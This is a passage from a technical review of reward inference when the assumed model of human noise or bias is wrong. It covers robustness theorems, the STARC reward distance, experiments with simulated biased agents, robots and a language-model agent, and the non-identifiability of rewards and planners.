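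This construction depends on choosing the person after seeing the data. Suppose actions range from 0 to 1, and people with θ near 1 prefer high actions while people with θ near 0 prefer low ones. If the only recorded action is exactly 1, the estimator infers that θ is near 1. But the person could have θ near 0 and also an extreme preference for actions in a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that this preference hardly changes the divergence between the person and the model, and the person would almost never act inside it. A fresh data set would therefore probably give a much better estimate. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

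Their encouraging theorem assumes *strong log-concavity*. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c > 0$. If $\tilde\pi$ is the assumed model, $\pi^*$ the true one, $\theta^*$ the true parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the estimate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[D\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

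The average on the right is over the states that the person visits. With unlimited data, the bound holds because the estimate $\tilde\theta$ minimises the divergence, which rises from its minimum by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2$. If the assumed model predicts behaviour well at the true parameters, the divergence there is small, so the true parameters can't be far from $\tilde\theta$.

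An analyst can't compute this bound from the data, because it depends on how well the model predicts behaviour at the true parameters, which are unknown. The fit at the estimated parameters can be perfect even when the estimate is poor.

The constant $c$ also depends on how noisy the agent is. For a Boltzmann choice between two options with $β = 1$, the curvature is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of choosing the better option. The value of $2/c$ is about 19 if the gap between the options is at most 2, about 300 if it is at most 5, and about 44,000 if it is at most 10.

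The table shows this effect for a Boltzmann chooser who also picks at random 2% of the time, when the analyst's model leaves out the random picks.

| True gap | Estimated gap | Error | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 4.08 | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 5.41 | 44 |

A few random picks barely affect the estimate of a small reward gap but halve the estimate of a large one. A Boltzmann chooser with a gap of 10 would make a mistake only about once in 22,000 choices, so nearly all the observed mistakes come from random picks. Those picks keep the estimated gap from exceeding ln 99, or about 4.6, however much the agent prefers the better option.

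Strong log-concavity can fail in simple sequential tasks. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid in which the value of moving up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As θ rises, moving up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, which log-concavity rules out.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

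Euclidean distance can be a poor measure of how different two rewards are. In the first example, the two rewards for the motorway and bridge differ only by potential shaping and always lead to the same choices, yet they are 33.5 units apart. A reward that puts one route ahead by 0.01 is very close to a reward that puts it behind by 0.01, but the best route is different under each.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that avoid both problems. The version that Skalse and Abate use in their 2024 paper has three steps:

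1. Consider all the rewards that differ from $R$ only by potential shaping or by changes that keep the expected reward of every action the same. Take the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.
2. Divide it by its norm, which removes the scale. (If the norm is zero, leave it as it is.)
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from every reward that does not.

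For the commuter whose alertness differs between morning and evening, the distance between the true gaps (1 and 1) and the estimated gaps (2 and 0.5) is 0.27. If the commuter had been equally alert at both times, the estimated gaps would have been equal and the distance would have been 0.

The main argument for this distance is that it limits how much an agent can lose when someone optimises the wrong reward. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R$. If the estimated reward $\hat R$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ costs at most

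$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \ \le\ U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R, \hat R),$$

where $U$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. There is also a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch really would be costly. Any other distance with both properties can differ from this one only by constant factors. An earlier measure called EPIC lacks them. It can put two rewards almost 1 apart even though they rank every policy identically.

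### Which wrong models are tolerable?

The 2022 paper by Skalse and Abate treated an estimate as either equivalent to the true reward or not, so it couldn't distinguish small errors from large ones. Their 2024 paper uses distances instead. Let $f$ be the assumed behavioural model and $g$ the agent's real one. They call $f$ *ε-robust* to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

- Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most ε. In other words, the estimator never ends up further than ε from the true reward.
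- Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most ε, so the estimator would also succeed if its model were right.
- Every policy that $g$ produces is one that $f$ can produce, so the estimator never meets behaviour that its model rules out.
- $f$ and $g$ are different models.

For Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, they find that the assumed model is ε-robust if and only if the agent always behaves as the model predicts for some substitute reward within ε of the agent's true reward. The estimator then recovers the substitute reward.

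A Boltzmann estimator is not ε-robust to trembles for any ε below 0.5. For the trembling commuter with route values of 2, 1 and 0, the Boltzmann estimate ranks the river road first and ties the other two, which puts it 0.26 from the true reward. If the values are instead 1, 0.99 and 0, the commuter is almost indifferent between the first two routes and strongly dislikes the third, but the estimate still ties the second and third. It is then about 0.50 from the true reward, no better than an estimate of zero for every route.

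Skalse and Abate prove that a behavioural model tolerates every small change in behaviour only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous behavioural model has this property over the set of all rewards, so the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, which are both continuous, lack it.

A small error in the noise model can greatly distort the estimated reward when an agent is nearly indifferent between its options. With β = 1, a commuter who prefers the river road to the high street by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference takes it 49.75% of the time. Their policies are almost identical, but the distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum. A noise model that is wrong by half a percentage point could therefore lead an analyst to infer the opposite preference.

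Skalse and Abate grant that this example isn't too worrying on its own, since few agents care so little about which route they take. But they show that requiring the reward to have a large norm doesn't solve the problem. Potential shaping can add large numbers that cancel out along every route, so a reward can have a large norm even when the agent hardly cares which route it takes.

A stricter requirement would limit the error. If the norm that remains after step 1, which measures only what affects choices, has both a lower and an upper limit, then a standard compactness argument shows that small enough changes in behaviour lead to small errors in a Boltzmann estimate. The upper limit excludes agents with gaps so large that they almost never err, whose behaviour barely reveals the sizes of those gaps. For example, an agent with gaps of 10 and 20 in two states behaves almost exactly like one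 with gaps of 20 and 10.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

The most surprising theorems in the 2024 paper concern the discount factor and the transition probabilities rather than the noise model. If the analyst gets either one even slightly wrong, the usual models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

In the original commuter example, the true γ is 0.9, each minute reduces the reward by one unit, and the motorway is better than the side streets by 1. An analyst who knows that β = 1 but assumes γ = 0.89 can fit the behaviour exactly with many different rewards. The table gives three of them, all with the side streets at −20 and the tunnel 5 below the bridge.

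| Estimated reward for the bridge | Estimated reward for the motorway | Motorway's advantage under the true γ |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10.1 | 0.9 |
| −100 | 70 | 0 |
| −200 | 159 | −1 |

Potential shaping relates these rewards, so they would be equivalent if γ were 0.89. They are not equivalent at the true value of 0.9, because the amounts that should cancel differ by 1% of the bridge's reward. The last row reverses the commuter's preference, but only because it describes someone who places an extremely high value on ten minutes on the motorway and finds the bridge unbearable. An analyst who knew that the bridge's reward was roughly −10 would make an error of only about 0.1.

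Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem when the reward can depend on where an action leads. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right ends up to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes has the same average as a reward of −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. The agent behaves the same way on the slippery grid under both rewards, so we can't tell from its behaviour which one it has, but without slipping, the second reward penalises moving right.

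Both theorems depend on what the data could not identify in the first place. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid both results, provided the restricted set still contains the true reward.

### Why the two analyses disagree

Hong and colleagues are optimistic that better models of people will give better estimates of what people want. Skalse and Abate conclude that even mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the estimated reward. Their theorems rest on different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other.

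| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Squared Euclidean distance between parameters | STARC distance |
| Several rewards fit equally well | Excluded by assumption | Allowed |
| Rewards that the guarantee must cover | The agent's true reward | Every reward in the set |

Uniqueness explains the disagreement about the discount factor. Hong and colleagues show that an error in γ increases the divergence between the true and assumed policies by at most

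$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The bound shrinks to zero as the error does, so a tiny mistake about γ can't reverse a preference. This is possible only because their assumptions exclude the family of equivalent rewards in the table above. If every entry of the reward function were free, shaping would leave the likelihood unchanged, and no $c > 0$ could satisfy log-concavity. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best-fitting reward.

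The optimistic bound can also be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of 3.6. Always assigning each action a probability of 1/2 would give a divergence of at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

The choice of distance determines how much an error about the nearly indifferent commuter matters. Mistaking +0.01 for −0.01 is negligible under Euclidean distance but the worst possible error under STARC. If the estimate will only guide the choice between those two routes, the commuter loses just 0.01 from a mistake, so Euclidean distance seems more sensible. But Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some new environments would amplify small differences between rewards, and they therefore give no guarantee about performance there. They also note that research on Bayesian inference has found both stability and instability,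 depending on how one measures the distance between models.

The pessimistic results depend on requiring ε-robustness to hold for every reward, which is stricter than many applications need. Mistaking one reward for a very different one is enough to violate ε-robustness, even if that pair of rewards is very unlikely to arise. Skalse and Abate suggest applying their definition only to a set of rewards that contains the true one with high probability.

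The optimistic analysis seems to apply better when the reward has a few parameters with understood meanings and the agent makes mistakes often enough to measure. The experiments by Hong and colleagues fit this description, since each has one unknown reward parameter. The pessimistic analysis is more relevant to a flexible reward function with thousands of free parameters, where the data don't rule out an estimate like the one in the last row of the table.

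### Experts with a nearby reward

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) obtain a more favourable result by assuming more about the expert. Their algorithm chooses the environments in which an expert gives demonstrations, so that the estimated reward will also work in other environments. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In an appendix, they allow the expert to depart from the assumed model, as long as a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment.

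A policy optimised for the estimated reward then performs about as well as the expert, apart from the usual sampling error. The loss beyond sampling error is at most proportional to the expert's shortfall under the true reward, and Villin and colleagues note that more demonstrations cannot remove it.

A wrong β is a special case, because it is equivalent to rescaling the reward. The resulting loss is at most proportional to

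$$\left(\frac{\beta_{\text{true}}}{\beta_{\text{assumed}}} - 1\right)^2,$$

so an error of 10% in β costs at most a twenty-fifth as much as this formula allows for an error of 50%. Skalse and Abate found that a wrong β had no cost at all because they considered only how the reward ranks policies. Villin and colleagues also count an entropy bonus, and the scale of the reward then determines how the agent trades reward against randomness.

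Confusing errors with taste shocks would violate their assumption. For the commuter who makes errors at the roundabout, an analyst who assumes taste shocks estimates each exit's reward at −0.30 when three exits are open and at 0.80 when only one is, and no single reward explains both results under that model.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Pooling demonstrators of different quality can cause large errors even if the analyst knows who is unreliable. A common approach gives each demonstrator their own β, with lower values for less reliable people. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that a maximum entropy estimator can remain wrong by a constant amount if the analyst sets these values in advance.

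The proof needs only two actions, one good demonstrator who almost always takes the better action, and several bad ones who always take the worse action. Suppose the two rewards are non-negative and sum to one, the good demonstrator has β = 5 and takes the better action 99% of the time, and the bad ones have β = 0.5. By the proof's formula, 22 bad demonstrators are enough to make the estimated reward of the worse action at least 0.5 higher than that of the better one.

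A low β doesn't prevent this, because Boltzmann choice with any positive β makes the better action more likely than the worse one. The model can represent a demonstrator who is close to random, but not one who is consistently wrong. The estimator therefore treats every bad demonstration as weak evidence that the worse action has the higher reward, and enough of them outweigh the evidence from one good demonstrator.

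Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by not assuming a noise model. For each demonstrator, the analyst sets an upper limit on how much expected reward that person loses compared with the best policy. The method then keeps every reward consistent with all the limits. In the example, a limit of 1 for the bad demonstrators excludes nothing, since the two actions can't differ by more than 1. A limit of 0.01 for the good demonstrator excludes any reward that favours the worse action by more than about 0.01.

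The guarantee depends on the limits being valid under the true reward, which the analyst doesn't know. If a declared limit is too strict, the method can discard the true reward. Even valid limits can leave many possible rewards, including one that gives every action the same value, so the method needs another rule to choose among them.

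## How large are the errors in experiments?

Measuring the error in an estimated reward requires knowing the true reward, which nobody knows for a real person. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people what they want doesn't solve this, because their answers may be biased too. Researchers therefore mostly simulate agents with a known reward and bias, then check how much of the reward an estimator recovers.

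### Biases mistaken for noise

Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of imperfect agent by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. One was the Boltzmann chooser. These are some of the others:

| Bias | Change to the agent's planning |
|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Raises each transition probability to a power $n$ and rescales, so a large $n$ makes the likeliest outcome seem certain |
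| Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each outcome's probability by $e^{\omega \times \text{value}}$ and rescales |
| Loss aversion | Shrinks large gains and losses logarithmically and multiplies losses by a factor $c$ |
| Neglect of duration | Counts the best moment of an episode instead of the total |
| Short horizon | Ignores everything more than $h$ steps ahead |

These agents acted in 20 random environments with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states each gave a reward that could take four values, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. A Bayesian estimator computed the probability of each candidate from 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour. Its score was the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. The log loss is zero if the estimator assigns all the probability to the true reward, and ln 64, or about 4.16, if it ignores the data and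 assigns equal probability to all 64 candidates.

When the estimator assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10 for every agent, it did far worse than when it used the correct model. Sometimes it did worse than the prior, so ignoring the behaviour would have been better. Whether the model was correct mattered much more than which bias the agent had.

Inference with a wrong model can do worse than no inference because each repeat of the same error is treated as new evidence. Suppose two rewards are equally likely, and a short-sighted commuter makes a choice that the assumed model gives a probability of 20% under the true reward and 80% under the false one. The log loss is 0.69 without inference, 1.61 after one such choice, and 6.9 after five, when the estimator gives the true reward a probability of one in 1,025. The loss keeps growing because the commuter makes the same error every morning, whereas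 random errors would tend to cancel out.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so these results don't directly show how much an agent would lose by acting on the wrong reward. Chan and colleagues give an example in which the mistake would matter. On a small grid, an agent that looks at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because it can't see a distant one. A Boltzmann estimator infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one, although the agent never compared them.

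An approximate model of the bias often avoided most of the error. In many cases, an estimator that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Modelling a short horizon as steep discounting, or the reverse, also helped. This agrees with the more optimistic theory of Hong and colleagues, though it did not hold in every case, and the estimator still has to assume roughly the right kind of bias.

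### Why a short-sighted driver can reveal more

Some biased agents were more informative than perfectly rational ones, provided the estimator knew the bias. In the random environments, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength setting where this was true. With 30 steps of behaviour, a strongly optimistic agent was the most informative. This comparison used the best setting for each bias, so it shows what is possible rather than typical. Many settings, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

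A driving simulation shows how a bias can help reward estimation. A driver wants to keep up speed while moving into the right lane, which contains two slower cars. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars, whether speed matters a little or a lot. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if speed matters little, but goes off the road to overtake the car in front if speed matters enough. An observer can therefore use the mistake to infer how much the driver cares about speed.

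Chan and colleagues gave speed one of four weights. Always identifying the correct one would provide ln 4, or about 1.39, nats of information. They also used a second estimator, which returns a single set of reward weights, and measured how closely the direction of those weights matched that of the true weights. They then optimised the estimated reward and scored the resulting drive, with 1 for the best possible drive and 0 for continuing straight at constant speed.

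| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the speed weight | Cosine similarity to the true reward | Score of the resulting drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The information figures closely fit the explanation. An observer gains ln 2 (0.693) nats from learning only whether the weight is one of the two highest, and 0.562 nats from learning only whether it is the highest. So the driver with the shortest horizon apparently overtook under two of the four weights, and the driver with a five-step horizon overtook under one.

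The last two columns show that a large error in the reward need not cause a large loss. With a seven-step horizon, the estimated reward pointed in a very different direction from the true one, but the resulting drive still scored 0.856. Chan and colleagues started the second estimator's search at the true reward weights to keep it from getting stuck on poor solutions, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

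Boltzmann errors reveal the strength of a preference for the same reason. Behaviour is informative if it changes when the reward changes, and good behaviour may stay the same. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though they didn't test this on people. An estimator that assumed the driver was rational would probably infer the wrong reward from the overtaking, perhaps one that gave no weight to staying on the road.

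### When the assumed model is nearly right

Chan and colleagues mainly compared right models with wrong ones. Hong and colleagues instead gradually increased the model's error and measured how the reward error grew.

Hong and colleagues ran their first tests on three small grids. An agent could settle for a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer path past lava to a goal worth 3, and 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. The estimator had to infer the value of the goal. Some agents underestimated the risk of an unintended move, and others discounted the future too steeply. The researchers calculated how often each agent would visit every state, so the errors came entirely from the wrong model, not from a shortage of data.

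In both cases, the reward error rose with the divergence between the agent's behaviour and the assumed model, but less than proportionally. It rose fastest when the divergence was small and more slowly as the divergence grew, so even small model errors could matter.

The divergence in behaviour predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. On one grid, the same mistake about unintended moves caused a larger reward error than on the others, and it changed the agent's behaviour more. A bias that is harmless in one task can therefore be serious in another.

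Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways or hadn't finished learning to fly.

They then collected flights from 10 people. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off to one side. An estimator that assumed skilled flying might therefore place the pad too close to where they crashed. Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate all 10 players and treated it as the true demonstrator. They mixed this policy with a nearly optimal one to create assumed models ranging from badly wrong to exactly right. The reward error fell as the share of the human policy increased.

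This shows that mistakes like those of real players don't necessarily make the estimate very inaccurate when the model is slightly wrong. But the experiment made improvement easy, because each new model moved directly towards the correct one. In practice, a researcher who improves a model of human behaviour might fix one bias and leave another that it had been offsetting. The imitation policy also hides differences between the players. Above all, the experimenters knew the true reward only because they had told people where to land, so the flights can show how people fail at an assigned task but not how well the method would recover goals that people had chosen for themselves.

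### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) studies agents that use *hyperbolic discounting*, a bias that changes which option they seem to prefer. A reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. With $k = 1$, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which it values at $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because it values them at $3.44 and $3.23. The agent therefore plans to wait for the larger reward, then switches to the smaller one when it gets close.

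Suppose someone prefers a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop, but the shortest path to the café passes the shop. A *naive* agent sets out for the café, but gives in on the way and eats a doughnut. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and takes a longer path that avoids the shop. A Boltzmann model would have to treat this detour as an error, even though the agent chose it deliberately.

Evans and colleagues considered an agent that ate at the doughnut shop in two episodes and took the longer path to eat at the café in one. A model without inconsistent discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise. A model that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. This probability rose when they gave heavy noise a lower prior probability, so the preference inferred by the second model also depended on an assumption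 about noise.

False beliefs can also look like noise. If an agent takes the longer path past a closed noodle shop, it may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. An estimator that assumes the agent knew would miss this preference, however strong it was.

To check whether the model's conclusions were reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same behaviour. Of 50 people who saw the three episodes, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a reported margin of 7 percentage points. That is close to the model's 0.59 but also consistent with an even split. In another experiment, people explained a single episode in their own words and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. These results show that people consider such explanations, but not which explanation is right, because there was no real agent with a true preference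 to compare them with.

The opposite mistake is to find a bias where there is none. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) simulated a perfect Bayesian learner choosing between options with random rewards, then fitted a common psychological model to its choices. The fitted model indicated that the learner gave too much weight to good news and to evidence for its earlier choices, although it had neither bias. A Bayesian learner changes its mind less as evidence accumulates, but the fitted model assumed constant learning rates, so the slowdown appeared as bias. Correcting for these apparent biases would mean changing choices that were already right.

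### Similar options and missing options

A Boltzmann model also depends on which options are included in its denominator. Near-copies together receive too much probability, as in the example of the pony and the two bicycles. This *duplicates problem* is worse for a robot that learns from movements, because there are infinitely many slightly different ways to move an arm around an obstacle.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each option's weight by the amount of company it has. For a short list of options the rule is

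$$P_i \propto \frac{e^{\beta v_i}}{\sum_k s(i,k)},$$

where $s(i,k)$ is the similarity between options $i$ and $k$, from 0 for unrelated options to 1 for identical ones. If the two bicycles have a similarity of 1 and everything has the same value, each bicycle gets half the weight of the pony. The pony's probability is then one half and each bicycle's is one quarter, as one would expect.

In a user study, Bobu and colleagues found that their model explained people's behaviour better than the Boltzmann model. Such a correction can reduce the error in a reward estimate even if it isn't exactly right. Suppose the pony and both bicycles are worth the same, but only 45% of people choose the pony, perhaps because a few care about a bicycle's colour. With β = 1, a Boltzmann estimator would put the pony 0.49 units above each bicycle, while the corrected rule would put it 0.20 units below.

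Bobu and colleagues also reported more accurate inference with their model in simple simulated environments where they knew the true reward, and they applied it to a robot arm that learned from people's demonstrations. However, the model needs a measure of similarity, and a wrong measure would introduce a new error.

The list may also include options that the person never considered, or omit some that they did. Suppose a commuter knows only two roads, which take 40 and 45 minutes, and chooses the faster one. An analyst doesn't know about the 45-minute road and wrongly thinks the commuter could have taken roads of 20 or 30 minutes, so the commuter seems to have chosen the slowest of three. The analyst concludes that the commuter enjoys long drives, when the commuter actually prefers short ones.

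Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated such mistakes on four grids with lava and a goal worth 2. For each kind of mistake, they measured how much reward a robot lost by using the wrong list of options instead of the right one. The median loss was zero for every kind, because the robot usually ended up with an equally good plan. But in cases like the commuter's, where each list contained options missing from the other and the best option was only on the robot's list, the average loss was 2.06, about the value of reaching the goal once, and the largest was 24.7, about twelve times that value.

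When the robot's list contained everything on the person's list plus some better options, the average loss was only 0.23. The person's choice still beat at least one alternative on the robot's list, which limited how badly the robot could misread it. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a longer list. This may worsen the duplicates problem, since a longer list is likely to contain more near-copies, and a plain Boltzmann model would count each one separately.

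### Recent tests with robots and language models

More recent work supports the finding that a consistent mistake can be less harmful than a random one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, to learn what each kind of behaviour indicated. In one test, a simulated robot arm circled around a point that was not its goal. Schwarzer and colleagues scored the results by distance, with 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for ending no closer than the start.

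| Source of the robot's behaviour | Score on a reaching task |
|---|---|
| True reward | 0.96 |
| Reward inferred by the trained network | 0.93 |
| Three methods that imitate or assume good demonstrations | 0 or below |

The network also worked with very noisy demonstrations, but it did substantially better when the arm made a consistent error that could be reversed. For example, if an arm always moves towards the mirror image of its goal, anyone who knows this rule can work out the goal exactly.

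The gap in the table overstates the effect of using the wrong behavioural model, because the network had also trained on 1,280 other tasks with known rewards, while the three competing methods had only the demonstrations for the task at hand. On an older grid benchmark, where the comparison was closer, the network recovered nearly all the available reward for six kinds of biased agent, with and without added Boltzmann noise. It matched or beat methods that assumed optimal or Boltzmann behaviour. All the demonstrators were simulated.

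Language models are another kind of demonstrator, and their errors are not designed by an experimenter. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. The researchers fitted a Boltzmann model to its moves, using the language model's internal activations to describe each position. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned before acting, the fitted model predicted 45.2% of its moves from positions left out of the fitting, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random among the four moves.

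A control experiment in a different grid makes a lack of information in the activations an unlikely explanation. The fitted model got 45.4% of test moves right when trained on the language model's own moves, and 96.0% when trained on the optimal moves. The activations therefore contained enough information to work out the optimal move, but the language model often made a different one.

Some of the agent's errors look more like action noise than false beliefs. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. But it could have answered using information that played no part in its original decision. The three cases were also chosen because they were failures, so they can't show how common this kind of error is.

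Changing β changed the scale of the estimated values but not the main pattern of results. The study measured a failure of prediction, which doesn't establish that Boltzmann choice gives the wrong reward for a language model, and the size of any error in the reward remains unknown. Some of the language model's moves were random by design, so even a perfect model of its behaviour couldn't have predicted them all. The experimenters also knew the agent's assigned goal but not whether it valued anything else.

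Language models aren't necessarily good substitutes for people in such experiments either. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared them with 110 people on four repeated-choice tasks. As its title indicates, the models showed biases similar to people's but learned differently, so a noise model that suits one group may not suit the other.

### Comparing the sizes of the errors

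The studies use different measures, so their numbers can't be compared directly. The losses from acting on a wrong reward range from none, in the typical case that Freedman and colleagues simulated, to complete failure on the robot task with misleading demonstrations. An average can hide how much the losses vary. In the worst class of wrong option lists, at least half the cases showed no loss or even a gain, but a few were disastrous.

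The largest errors occurred when the agent made consistent mistakes that looked like preferences under the assumed model. Errors were smaller when the model had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or when the mistake left the ranking of the available plans unchanged. A single measure of how far behaviour departs from the model doesn't distinguish these cases well. For example, two commuters may each take the second-best road on 20% of mornings, one at random and the other whenever the better road requires planning ahead, and these patterns affect the reward estimate differently.

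Most of these demonstrators were simulated, usually with one bias of constant strength. The experiments with a correct model gave the estimator the exact rule that generated the behaviour, so they show the most that better modelling could achieve. Real people combine several biases, whose effects might partly cancel or reinforce each other. The human participants mostly interpreted someone else's behaviour or performed an assigned task. These experiments are good evidence that a wrong noise model can cause large errors, but much weaker evidence of how large the errors usually are for people pursuing their own goals.

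## Can the noise model be learned from the behaviour itself?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the noise model and the reward can't both be learned from behaviour alone, however much of it the analyst observes. Estimating the two together from behaviour therefore can't be relied on to correct the distortion that a wrong noise model causes in the reward.

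They split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a behavioural model $p$, which they call a *planner*. The planner turns any reward function into a policy. The analyst knows the agent's policy $\pi$ exactly and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

### Every reward fits every policy

For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Suppose a commuter always takes the river road. These pairs all fit:

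| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always takes the best route | River road 1, other routes 0 |
| Always takes the worst route | River road −1, other routes 0 |
| Takes the river road whatever it is worth | Zero for every route |

The ambiguity remains even when choices are noisy. In the Boltzmann formula, β = 1 with route values of 2, 1 and 0 gives the same probabilities as β = −1 with values of −2, −1 and 0. Analysts exclude the second description by requiring β to be positive, but no observed choice could confirm that it is.

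Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help either, because in every environment an agent that minimises $-R$ behaves exactly like one that maximises $R$. This ambiguity is therefore harder to resolve than the one from potential shaping, which suitable changes of environment can remove.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Their argument runs as follows:

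1. A program for any pair that fits the policy becomes a program for the policy itself with one short addition, an instruction to apply $p$ to $R$.
2. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any of the pairs in the table. For example, one can give each action that the agent takes a reward of 1, give all others 0, and let the planner maximise immediate reward.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
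4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so the true pair and its exact opposite have almost the same complexity.
5. The true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

The first four steps need a programming language in which the instructions are short. A language with the true pair built in as a single symbol would favour that pair, but nobody could design it without already knowing which pair is true.

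Two pairs with almost the same complexity can still differ greatly in probability. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more probable. But the argument gives no reason to expect the true pair to be shorter than its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the fifth step without proving it. A full account of someone's biases must specify how strong each one is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also think that much of this information is missing from the policy, since people disagree about which choices are irrational and sometimes change their minds. Even if the fifth step is wrong, simplicity doesn't reliably identify the true pair, because the degenerate pairs are still close to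 the minimum complexity.

The theorem rules out inferring the noise model from a policy and a general preference for simplicity alone. It does not rule out inference that also uses what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what agents plausibly want and how they go wrong. People presumably rely on such assumptions when they agree about each other's mistakes.

It also doesn't rule out using evidence other than the policy. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging his hand from his confidence. She takes the same action in both cases but reaches it by a different calculation. Someone who could inspect that calculation might tell the two cases apart, provided they knew what each part of it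 represented.

### Learning a bias across tasks

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tries to learn the demonstrator's planner with a neural network, assuming that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption isn't enough by itself, because an agent that minimises the opposite reward would also plan consistently, so the paper tests two additional assumptions.

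In one version, the analyst knows the true reward in some tasks. The network learned the planner from 7,000 such tasks, and the researchers then used that planner to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other version, the analyst knows no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learned to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted its planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

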